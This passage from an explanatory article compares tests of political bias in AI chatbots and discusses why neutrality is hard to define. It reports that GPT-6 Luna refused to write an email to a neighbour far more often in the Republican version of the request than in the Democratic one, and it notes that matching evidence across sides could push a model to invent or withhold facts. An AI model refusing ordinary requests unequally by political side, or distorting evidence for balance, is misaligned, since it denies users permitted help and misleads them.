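| Algorithms+Elections Project | Answer users in their own accounts | The same slant for every user |

A model can pass one test and fail another. If ChatGPT gave everybody the same left-leaning answer, it would pass the Princeton test but fail the Post's. Results also depend on the topics chosen. The Post and the Chalmers team both tested Grok 4.3, which gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers to the Post's questions but was the most conservative of six models on several Swedish questions. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, which instead measure the positions a model states as its own.

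Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models as judges for their main results, while the Princeton team used one from each company. The later tests used mostly newer models, so some of their disagreement with the companies' early figures may be due to differences between model versions.

### Symmetry without a neutral standpoint

Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible and can only be approximated. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise the argument: neutrality has several meanings that can conflict, and removing all political judgement is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. Someone has to decide which questions are contested, which views deserve to be included and which words are loaded. The political centre also differs between countries. In an earlier US study with a similar design, every model leaned towards the Democrats, but a position that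 is left of centre in America can be ordinary in Sweden. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan School of Information, wants companies to state which values their design decisions reflect.

We can test whether a model treats political sides equally without a theory of the political centre, as long as the two requests we compare really are counterparts. In repeated trials by The Stochastic Parrot, GPT-6 Luna treated the two sides unequally. It declined to write an email to a neighbour 7 times out of 10 in the Republican version and once in the Democratic version.

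That condition fails when the facts favour one side. For example, a model might be asked to argue that vaccines cause autism and then that they do not, but only the second position has good evidence behind it. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both responses is similarly strong, which a model could achieve here only by inventing evidence for one side or withholding it from the other. Anthropic's instructions limit the problem by requiring factual accuracy and promising the best case for "most" viewpoints rather than all. The Decoder raises the same objection to the Post's test, because some of the right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Wikipedia's due-weight rule avoids equal treatment in such cases, but somebody then has to judge which sources are reliable.

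Many political questions mix facts and values. The death penalty debate, for example, involves both the factual question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether the state may ever execute someone. A fair answer can treat both moral positions with equal care and still report the evidence on deterrence accurately, even if that helps one side.
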